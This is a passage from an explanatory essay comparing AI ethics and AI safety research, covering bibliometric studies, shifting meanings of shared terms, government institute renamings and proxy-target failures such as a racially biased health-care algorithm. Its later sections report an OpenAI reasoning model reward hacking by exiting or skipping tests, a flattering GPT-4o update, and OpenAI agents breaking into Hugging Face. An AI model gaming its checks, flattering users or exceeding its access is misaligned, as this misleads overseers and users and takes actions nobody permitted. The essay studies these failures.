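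The 59 bridging papers contained almost no technical work. None addressed robustness and adversarial resilience, meaning how well a system copes with unfamiliar inputs or deliberate attacks. About 12 would have done so at the rate found in disengaged papers (20%). The pattern for fairness was similar, though not statistically significant. Papers that engaged with the other field, or integrated its concerns, mentioned discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers but were less likely to offer methods for reducing it.

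### How far to trust the judge

The robustness result may partly reflect the instructions that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gave the language model. They told it that a shared topic is not engagement, and that a paper combining a fairness metric with a robustness technique doesn't integrate the fields unless it connects fairness and robustness as concerns of the two fields. Showing that a lack of robustness leads to discrimination was not enough. These rules are sensible for finding papers about the relationship between the fields. But they would classify a technical paper that borrowed a method from the other field without comment as disengaged, and technical papers are the least likely to discuss research communities.

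To check the model's scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rarer modes. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. This raised kappa to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration.

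The higher figures are not independent evidence that the model was right, because the human raters had read its arguments by then. Some of those arguments were no doubt good, since people miss things in long papers. But the first figures better show how clear the categories are, and they suggest that two careful readers would often disagree about whether a paper bridges or merely coexists. With 59 papers in one group and 72 in the other, a few dozen changes would change the overall result.

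The check on the disengaged group was much lighter, covering only 100 randomly chosen papers. If 3% of the nearly 3,400 papers that the model labeled disengaged deserved a rarer label, about 100 papers would be mislabeled, and the sample would contain only about three of them. Disengagement would still be above 92%. The finding that most papers ignore the other field is therefore fairly safe, but the exact split among the rest is less reliable.

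The results of a third study depended just as much on its definitions. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, most of which Roytburg and Miller had also covered. AI safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook AI ethics. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. But Silva defined AI ethics as research on harms to people and groups and assigned each paper to only one field, which almost guaranteed a large difference.

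The same study also compared vocabulary, which is a better test because it doesn't depend on how Silva sorted the papers into fields. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in terms of safety. More than half of the 254 appeared at FAccT, AIES and a smaller conference called EAAMO, which together published 2.5% of all the papers. Someone who reads only papers from the big machine-learning conferences would see very little of this work.

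### Five openings for joint work

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh went on to look for agreement among the 163 papers that were not disengaged. A language model listed the risks and remedies that each paper discussed and noted its position on them. The papers endorsed 71% of these, accepted 26% with conditions, and contested just 1.4%. This is a surprisingly low figure for a group that includes 32 confronting papers, and it should be treated with some caution because nobody checked this stage independently. From the results they picked five opportunities for bridging:

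- *What evaluations prove.* About three quarters of these papers, in both fields, ask what it takes to support a claim about safety. AI ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks don't clearly define what they measure. AI safety researchers found that a probe meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may be picking up something else, such as the word "not".
- *How safeguards interfere with each other.* Some methods for reducing toxic language have biased models against marginalised groups. There is also a mathematical proof that making a system both robust and private is harder than doing either alone.
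- *Open models.* AI safety papers mostly discuss how people might misuse a model that anyone can download. AI ethics papers ask who controls AI and who can afford it. Technical proposals that deal with both are missing.
- *Many AI systems acting together.* Systems that are safe individually may collude, or fail at the same time because they share components. Only six of the papers discuss this.
- *Public oversight of the race between developers.* Oversight is a subject in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from AI safety but only one of the 21 from AI ethics. It appears in seven of the 26 AI ethics papers that confront AI safety, so the interest is there.

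The case for studying evaluations looks strongest, because researchers in both fields already make nearly the same argument about them. The case for studying how safeguards interfere with each other looks almost as strong, since a developer has to choose a combination of safeguards whether or not anyone has studied it. The opportunity for shared work on oversight is more political. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concede that bridging the two fields could sometimes dilute meaningful governance, and that confrontation may then be more useful.

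### A trading zone inside AI safety

AI safety also has divisions of its own. In 2026 a group of social science PhD students posted *What holds AI safety together?*, a study of co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. University and company researchers formed separate clusters, but over 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network.

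Most of the researchers who connected the co-authorship network had worked in more than one place. Those with several affiliations made up less than 10% of authors but over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. Most had moved between universities and industry in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but ranked well below leading universities as connectors, because their staff wrote mainly with one another.

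The students conclude that AI safety looks more like a trading zone, in Galison's sense, than a unified field, with universities, companies and nonprofits exchanging knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while keeping their autonomy. This is plausible, but a co-authorship network can't establish it. The network shows that people from different institutions wrote papers together, not what each institution gave or received. The collaborators may also have shared the same goals from the start.

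The choice of papers is another weakness. The students picked them by hand, with help from LessWrong, university reading lists and a textbook, to capture what practitioners see as the canon. Commenters thought 200 papers were too few, and one pointed out that the MATS fellowship alone had contributed to about 185. The same commenter suggested that universities might look central because fellowship programmes take their mentors from other institutions. The students agreed that this could distort the results and said they planned to compare them with a larger collection.

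The network suggests that people can work together despite a divide. Companies and universities have different incentives and rules about secrecy, but AI safety researchers still move between them. These studies have found no equally common career path between AI safety nonprofits and AI ethics departments.

### Exchange that leaves no trace in a paper

Co-authorship is good evidence that people worked together, but it doesn't reliably show whether ideas have spread. An AI safety researcher can learn from a FAccT paper, a talk or a colleague without ever writing with an AI ethics researcher. Roytburg and Miller accept this, and describe their result as a measure of social and institutional separation. Co-authors may also learn little from each other if they write separate halves of a paper.

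Citations would be better evidence of who reads whom. Roytburg and Miller considered using them, as did the PhD students, but both teams decided against it, partly because researchers cite work for reasons ranging from real reliance on it to politeness. Neither of the large studies counts forum posts, where AI safety researchers do much of their arguing, so both would miss a debate with an AI ethics researcher on LessWrong.

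Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the titles and abstracts of the two fields have become more similar over the years, mainly because AI safety papers have become more like AI ethics papers. This could be a sign that ideas are spreading, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that it could also come from researchers in both fields using the same AI tools to write.

*Studying People to Study AI* surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them to find out why people stay within their own circles. Technical researchers worked across disciplines less often than the others and tended to put less value on research with human participants. Some obstacles were practical, such as a lack of time, money and access to participants, and many people also described tension with mentors or institutions. Most of the recruiting was through a conference designed to bring ethics and safety together, so people willing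 to work across the two fields are probably overrepresented in the sample.

The survey grouped people by method instead of by field, and its results suggest that the labels "ethics" and "safety" may hide another division, between mathematicians and engineers and people who study law, policy or philosophy. Both fields contain both groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh saw something similar in the papers, where authors who engaged with the other field mostly wrote about values and governance rather than engineering.

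## What shared words mean in each field

Suppose a company asks an AI ethics researcher and an AI safety researcher to plan a chatbot's release together. They quickly agree that it must be safe, unbiased, transparent and subject to oversight. They may still disagree about most of what the company should do, because each of those words usually means something different in each field.

The table gives the usual meanings, with an invented sentence for each. "Emphasis" means the two fields would do the same kind of work on different examples. "Misunderstanding" means two people could plan different work while thinking they had agreed.

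| Term | AI ethics | AI safety | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping harm to people acceptably low in ordinary use. "A benefits system that wrongly cuts people off is unsafe." | Preventing catastrophe, especially loss of control. "It isn't safe until we know it won't resist shutdown." | Misunderstanding |
| Alignment | Fit with the values of the people a system affects, who may disagree. "Aligned with whom?" | Making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. "It hides its mistakes, so it's misaligned." | Misunderstanding |
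| Harm | Damage to people and groups, usually from systems already in use. "The tool harmed tenants by flagging them as criminals." | Damage that more capable systems might do, usually on a large scale. "It could help someone harm thousands of people." | Emphasis |
| Risk | Often a cause of harm. "Poor testing is a serious risk." | Often a possible disaster or its probability. "The risk of losing control is 5%." | Misunderstanding |
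| Bias | Systematic disadvantage for a group. "The hiring tool is biased against women." | Often any systematic error. "The scoring model is biased towards long answers." | Misunderstanding |
| Robustness | Staying accurate and fair for different people and places. "Its accuracy isn't robust across hospitals." | Behaving acceptably on unfamiliar inputs or under attack. "The filter isn't robust to coded requests." | Emphasis |
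| Transparency or interpretability | People can find out how a system was built and why it made a decision. "The applicant deserves an explanation." | Researchers can find out what happens inside a model. "We found the part that represents lying." | Misunderstanding |
| Accountability or oversight | Somebody answers for harm and puts it right. "Who compensates the people it misjudged?" | People can check a system's work and correct it. "We must supervise code that no human can follow." | Misunderstanding |
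| Red-teaming | Attacking a system to find its failures, often in a particular use. "Nurses red-teamed the medical chatbot." | Attacking a system to find its failures, often dangerous abilities. "The red team got it to describe a nerve agent." | Emphasis |

These are tendencies, and plenty of people use a word in the other field's sense. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found support for several of these tendencies when they sorted papers by topic. For example, AI ethics papers mostly treated governance as a way of assigning liability, while AI safety papers focused more on keeping systems technically reliable. But only one of the two researchers sorted the papers, using titles and abstracts, and nobody checked the sorting independently.

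The word "transparency" could easily disrupt the chatbot plan because it can mean different things. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) contrasts research on what happens inside models with research on algorithmic recourse, which helps people understand and perhaps challenge an automated decision. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with £3,000 more income. She could use this to reapply, but she would learn little about how the model works. A researcher who traced the model's internal calculations might be able to predict its mistakes and still have nothing useful to tell her.

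"Risk" is ambiguous even within one field. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists four meanings: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. If a chatbot has a 1% chance of giving wrong medical advice in a consultation and the average claim costs $500,000, the risk in the fourth sense is $5,000 per consultation. Someone using the second sense would instead list the lack of testing on medical questions. Both belong in a plan, but nobody can rank a missing test against a dollar figure.

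The words marked "emphasis" cause less trouble. A nurse who tests whether a chatbot will give a fatal dosage and a chemist who tests whether it will give instructions for making a nerve agent have different worries, but they can use the same software and learn from each other's records.

### What counts as AI safety

David Krueger recently heard a researcher say "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and he thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he recalls that after the term "AI safety" broadened around 2015, some people used "alignment" for the narrower problem of stopping a superintelligent system from killing everyone in pursuit of the wrong goals. When he wrote his doctoral thesis in 2021, "alignment" had become the more popular name for technical work on existential risk. People now often use "AI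 safety" to mean existential safety again, although the term also covers wider concerns.

If Krueger is right, a researcher's choice between "safety" and "alignment" reveals little about what they work on unless one knows the year.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to choose the most useful definition of "AI safety". On their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI, which would include bias, privacy and misinformation. They think many AI safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but that in practice the field often follows one of two narrower ones, limiting AI safety either to catastrophes from future systems or to work that uses the methods of safety engineering.

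They think a definition should explain why the familiar projects of AI safety belong together and should help reduce harm.

On the first definition, they point out that most technical AI safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both, so a definition limited to catastrophe would separate two problems with the same cause. Theoretical work on whether intelligent systems would seek power has been central to the field, but a definition limited to engineering would exclude it.

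Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare imaginary research communities. One chooses projects and experts purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The others first rule out anything that isn't about catastrophe or isn't engineering. They expect the first community to prevent the most harm. They recommend that AI companies stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, that conferences accept work on both kinds of harm, and that funders stop requiring a link to catastrophe.

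They acknowledge that someone worried about extinction might object that this would take resources away from the worst dangers. They reply that work on catastrophe would no longer come first automatically, but would still come first if it prevented the most harm, which they suspect it would not.

Their point about common causes is convincing. The comparison of communities is weaker, because they stipulate that the first community picks the projects that prevent the most harm. A real funder would have to weigh a small chance of extinction against discrimination that is certainly happening, and the two fields disagree about how to do that. A funder with a broad remit might also favour whatever is easiest to measure.

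AI ethics could also lose something in a merger. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that their definition leaves out much work on legitimate power, recourse, and justice for people AI has already harmed. An AI ethics researcher could reasonably fear that a merged field would fund harm prevention and neglect this other work.

Wang prefers to leave the definition of "AI safety" open, and treats the term as a boundary object that groups can share without agreeing on its meaning. He compares two American documents. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022, calls for "safe and effective systems". It focuses on harm under ordinary operating conditions, including discrimination, and its remedies include independent audits and limits on data use. California's bill SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, focused on mass casualties and very large financial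 damage, partly from malicious people using a model in ways that ordinary users never would.

A system could meet either standard and fail the other. SB 1047 would not cover a hiring tool that rejects women but could not cause mass casualties. A chatbot that treats all its users fairly could satisfy the Blueprint and still help one of them build a weapon.

Wang's best example of the word "safety" bringing groups together is President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which used it to cover civil rights, labour disruption and biosecurity. At the Bletchley summit that year, Vice President Kamala Harris used the same flexibility to challenge the agenda. She asked of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, "is that not existential for her?"

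The order uses "safety" in several senses, but this doesn't show that it led civil rights lawyers and biosecurity experts to coordinate any work. Wang also sees a danger in using the word so loosely. American officials could present restrictions on selling advanced chips to China as a safety measure, though he thinks rising tension between the two countries may increase existential risk as much as reduce it.

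### How governments changed the word

In 2025 the British and American governments both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the UK institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, and excludes bias and freedom of speech from its focus. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

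Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, disagreed. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said he was "deeply concerned" because the government had earlier promised to tackle a range of harms to people and society through the agency.

Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the parliamentary committee that oversees his department. He said the department was addressing bias through a grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI responsibly. He added that Britain could not ignore risks that come from the models themselves rather than from people misusing them. The institute therefore kept the main concern of AI safety but lost that of AI ethics. Kyle's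 stated reasons were security and public expectations, so the change is poor evidence that fear of extinction pushed out work on bias.

The arrangements for fairness outside the institute were thin:

- The Fairness Innovation Challenge began in 2023 and provided a little over £465,000, according to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), in which Kyle's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the findings that December.
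- In January 2025, the government had already merged its former data-ethics centre into other teams, as the centre's staff announced in the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025).
- In May 2026, DSIT redirected its work on ethics guidance to speed up the replacement of outdated computer systems, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026).
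- In July 2026, the government abolished DSIT. At least one of its AI teams moved to a new business department, according to ICAEW (2026), a professional body for accountants.

By mid-2026 the department that Kyle had said was dealing with bias no longer existed, though some fairness work may have continued in the new department or at the regulators that supported the challenge.

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) criticises "censorship and regulations" and directs the centre's evaluations towards "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. This wording leaves out bias. It also fits AI safety poorly, since much of the field studies failures that nobody can demonstrate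 yet. Carvao (2025) described the change as a turn away from both long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and global competitiveness.

The meaning of "bias" was changing in Washington too. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that a presidential directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach scientists at NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre. In 2026 NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six new task groups, including one on "bias and limitations of generative tools". AI ethics researchers could do useful work in that group, but it isn't clear from the group's name whether "bias" means discrimination, political slant or both.

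By October 2026, the American centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name included a subject that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had avoided ten years earlier as needlessly speculative. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, so neither field could learn much from its tests.

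### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone worked at institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that studied the future of AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that when people call an issue "near-term" or "long-term", they may be answering any of four questions:

- **Capabilities.** Does the issue concern today's systems or much more advanced ones?
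- **Impacts.** Will the effects come soon or far in the future?
- **Certainty.** Do researchers understand the issue well, or is it speculative?
- **Extremity.** Is the aim to deal with harms of every size, or mainly with very large ones?

The first two questions are about time, and the other two are about reasons for choosing a topic. Each answer is a matter of degree, and the answers can differ for the same system. A present-day system can have effects that last for generations, for example by entrenching inequality or changing what people expect of privacy. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers would neglect such effects because they fit neither label.

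The labels can also obscure what people disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom's case for existential risk by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superhuman AI coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides actually disagreed about whether anyone could usefully work on the problem yet, and how important it was to try.

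Faster AI progress has made "long-term" more misleading. In 2024, Häggström proposed dropping the term because many leading experts thought the event it referred to might happen within the decade. Krueger objects that the older phrase "long-term safety" implied from the start that existential risk was far away.

AI progress mainly changes which problems count as near-term or long-term. AI systems acting outside human control had long been the standard example of a "long-term" problem, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were existing systems that did immediate damage. Extinction is still a speculative and extreme danger. Someone who works on biased benefits software because its harms are certain still has that reason to do so.

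### Sudden and gradual existential risk

Kasirzadeh asks how, rather than when, an existential catastrophe would happen. On the "decisive" view, which she considers the conventional one, it would be abrupt and most likely caused by a superintelligent system. On her "accumulative" view, many smaller disruptions would weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock caused an irreversible collapse.

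She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which fake media have ruined public debate and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments watch their citizens closely, and attackers can get into larger networks through badly secured household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments can't restore order because hardly anyone trusts what they hear, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

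In this story, several AI systems each damage part of society, and each kind of damage makes the others worse. None of these systems is superintelligent or has to take over the world. In a decisive catastrophe, by contrast, one source of disruption reaches everything. Kasirzadeh therefore wants decisive risks regulated through central control of the most advanced AI, and accumulative risks through a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share data.

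She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but societies recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

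Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that nobody in such scenarios fights back effectively. He argues that people who saw AI damaging their jobs and institutions would organise, and that their opposition might slow or reverse the damage. He makes the same criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and politics.

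Jedlička overstates his case when he writes that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes risks worse. She allows for temporary recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance, though their resistance provokes more surveillance. He is right that she doesn't explain why opposition would keep failing. But opposition wouldn't necessarily make the future safer, since Jedlička himself expects that conflict over AI could be among the technology's most serious disruptions.

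Kasirzadeh hopes that the accumulative view can reconcile the two fields. The view gives AI safety researchers a reason to care about manipulation and surveillance, which AI ethics researchers already study. It gives them less reason to care about serious harms that never threaten civilisation, and Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social risk could become existential.

Her term has also begun to change meaning. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses "accumulative AI risk" for harms that build up through everyday AI use, and calls for them to receive sustained attention, as existential risks do. For Kasirzadeh, accumulation is one way an existential catastrophe could happen. Two people who agree to study accumulative risk could now disagree about whether they are studying existential risk.

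### A test for shared technical problems

Since a common word is such weak evidence, a claim that AI ethics and AI safety share a technical problem should pass three steps:

1. **The same word is used.** Researchers in both fields give the problem the same name.
2. **The same formal structure is present.** If one writes down what each field measures, what can vary and what counts as failure, the two descriptions have the same form.
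3. **A method has crossed over.** A method from one field has solved a problem posed by the other.

"Bias" shows how a problem can pass the first step and fail the second. For a lender, an AI ethics researcher might compare equally creditworthy applicants from two groups:

```
group bias = approval rate for group A − approval rate for group B
```

An AI safety researcher might study a model that scores a chatbot's answers, and compare its scores with those that people give:

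```
scoring bias = model's average score − people's average score
```

If a lender approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, the group bias is 20 percentage points. If a model scores long answers 7 out of 10 on average and people score them 5, the scoring bias is 2 points. Group bias is a difference between two groups of people, while scoring bias is a difference between a measurement and what it is meant to measure, so removing one needn't affect the other.

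The two structures can also occur in the same case. Suppose the scoring model marks answers in one dialect 2 points lower than people do, but scores answers in another dialect correctly. Its scoring error then differs between groups, so researchers in both fields could describe the same problem and test the same fix.

The third step is the hardest. It requires a method from one field to address a problem from the other well enough to satisfy the people who posed it. A partial solution can count if it clearly improves on what they had before. Methods that both fields took from elsewhere don't count, so red-teaming doesn't qualify, because soldiers and computer security experts practised it first.

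Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields have papers on changing data, explaining models and learning human values. This overlap satisfies the first step and makes the second plausible, but the third requires someone to identify a particular method and show what it did for the other field.

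## Wrong targets and changing data

Two problems, proxy targets and distribution shift, come closer than bias to passing this test. A proxy target is a quantity that a developer can measure and uses in place of what people want. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it processes in use. Researchers in both fields work on both problems, though often under different names.

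### How a proxy goes wrong

Call the thing people want U and the thing they measure V. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to be helpful (U) and trains it to get high ratings from users (V). These are invented scores out of 10:

| Answer | Helpfulness (U) | User rating (V) |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4 | 5 |
| Correct and clear | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong but flattering | 2 | 9 |

As long as the chatbot produces only vague or correct answers, the correct ones score higher on both V and U, so ratings look like a good target. With more training, it may start to produce flattery, which raises V by one point but lowers U by six. Users rate answers the same way as before, but the system now optimizes more strongly for ratings. A proxy that works for a weak system can therefore fail as the system gets stronger.

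Proxies can also do serious harm when nothing is pushing on them, as one American health-care algorithm did.

### Spending as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. This help is expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need it most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used algorithms. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

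They had access to the algorithm's inputs, its outputs and the exact quantity it predicted, which outsiders rarely get. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to give each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

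Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

The algorithm predicted medical spending well, as its makers had trained it to do. Patients at the median score cost about the same the following year ($5,147 if they were Black and $4,995 if they were white), so checking its predictions against spending would have revealed little wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate predictions of spending underestimated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and his co-authors suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the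 health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

To see how much the target mattered, they trained three new algorithms in the same way on different targets and looked at who ended up in the top 3% of scores:

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs captured | Share of active chronic conditions captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
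| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients above the cut-off, but it missed some of the most expensive patients. The same paper also reports a larger rise, from 17.7% to 46.5%, in a simulation where Obermeyer and his co-authors replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. None of the new targets brought the share close to 46.5%.

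The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the target caused most of the bias, but weaker evidence about patients' lives, because the test used existing records and the new version had not yet gone into use.

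Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

### Testing whether a target measures the right thing

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) explains this kind of failure in general terms. Social scientists call something that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence or social class, a construct, and they call the way they turn it into numbers its operationalisation. Health need is a construct, and spending was the algorithm's operationalisation of it. Jacobs and Wallach think that many of the harms fairness researchers study come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation, and that computer scientists tend to miss this mismatch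 because they treat the measurement as the thing itself.

They propose checking a measure's reliability and its validity. A reliable measure gives similar results when the construct hasn't changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, got an effectiveness score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, so it is hard to believe that the score measured his teaching. Validity is about whether the measure captures the right thing. It is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. Four of them are particularly useful for choosing a training target:

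- **Content validity.** Does the measure cover what matters and leave out what doesn't? Spending reflects access to care as well as illness.
- **Convergent validity.** Does it agree with measures that researchers have already validated? Agreement with unvalidated ones proves little. Two tools that both use arrests as a proxy for crime will tend to agree, and both will miss crimes that never led to an arrest.
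- **Predictive validity.** Does it predict related facts that its makers left out of it? Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally ill.
- **Consequential validity.** What happens to people when an institution uses it? Sicker Black patients missed out on help.

The other three concern whether the results look plausible, whether the measure accidentally picks up a different construct, and whether it supports what researchers already know about the subject.

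If the health-care company had applied the predictive test before release, it would probably have found the problem, since hospital records contained diagnoses and blood results. Tests of a measure are less decisive when people disagree about what it should measure. They can show that spending is a poor measure of illness, but not whether a programme should favour the sickest patients or those treatment would help most.

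Jacobs and Wallach also describe people gaming a proxy. Many American school districts judged teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores, and some used the results to decide which teachers kept their jobs. In response, schools manipulated scores and teachers taught to the test. AI safety researchers worry about much the same behaviour in AI systems.

### When the system finds the loophole

In March 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker reported reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task, in a reasoning model they were training on programming problems. The model was supposed to write code that passed a set of tests. It learned to end the program before all the tests had run, or to skip the tests, which let it earn the reward for code that didn't work.

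The researchers caught this by having a second model read the first one's written reasoning. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found this kind of monitoring only in AI safety papers. The Hugging Face break-in is a less clear case, because finding out how a test works is different from cheating on it, but it shows how far a search for a better score can go.

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter people or agree with them when they are wrong, is a proxy failure like the one in the invented example above. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, because the updated model was too flattering. The company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users.

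Sycophancy interests both fields for different reasons. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list it among the risks that AI safety papers cover, and emotional over-reliance on AI among those that AI ethics papers cover. A safety researcher might ask why training on approval produced a model that misleads people, while an ethics researcher might ask what happens to a lonely person who talks to the model every night. Both could use the same conversations as data, but a model could pass a test for false agreement and still encourage dependence.

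All of these cases have a U and a V, so they share a formal structure. They differ in what opens the gap between the two:

| Case | Wanted (U) | Measured (V) | What opens the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-care algorithm | Health need | Medical spending | Unequal access to care |
| Teacher scores | Good teaching | Change in test scores | Unequal schools, and people gaming the tests |
| Programming model | Working code | Tests passed | The model's search for ways to pass |
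| Sycophantic chatbot | Helpful answers | Users' approval | Training that favours whatever pleases people |

The health-care algorithm was a fixed predictor that could not change anyone's medical bills, and a better target removed most of the error. An agent that can try many strategies is harder to fix, because once a developer closes one loophole, training rewards the agent for finding another. Better targets still help, but someone has to keep checking how the agent pursues them.

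The cases also differ in whether anyone chose the wrong target. The health-care company chose to predict spending because the programmes were partly meant to save money and the Society of Actuaries had compared ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted costs. Patients or regulators could have argued with that choice if they had known about it. But nobody at OpenAI wanted a model that skipped its tests. The remedy for the first kind of mistake is to give more people a say in what an institution measures, which people in AI ethics have long demanded. The second is mostly an engineering problem, though a company still decides how much checking to do before release.

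### "Concrete Problems" and real accidents

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, written at the AI Now Institute, Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested the vocabulary of AI safety against failures that had already happened. They matched real cases to three of the five problems in "Concrete Problems": safe exploration, side effects and scalable oversight. They did not cover reward hacking or distributional shift.

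Their example for scalable oversight is another proxy failure. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson that was meant to recommend cancer treatments. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so Watson learned from official guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to use, and it adapted badly to new evidence. In 2018 regulators approved a drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. No doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on a patient before the project ended.

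Raji and Dobbe discuss safe exploration using the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator, who was supposed to intervene, was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could have caught this habit by reviewing recordings of their operators, but they rarely reviewed them. American accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety features often fail because people don't engage with them, even when the features work as designed.

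They also object to treating harm as something a well-meaning designer didn't foresee. Netflix released viewing records for a public contest to improve its recommendations and was sued over customer privacy. The company benefited from the data while its subscribers carried the risk, so calling the harm a "side effect" hides a conflict of interest. They think the people a system affects should help set its safety requirements.

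The Uber case is persuasive, partly because it rests on an official investigation. But this short workshop paper covers only a few cases its authors chose, so it can't show how common such causes are. The cases also predate agents that look for loopholes. The programming model would have skipped its tests even in a company with an excellent safety culture, although such a company would be more likely to notice.

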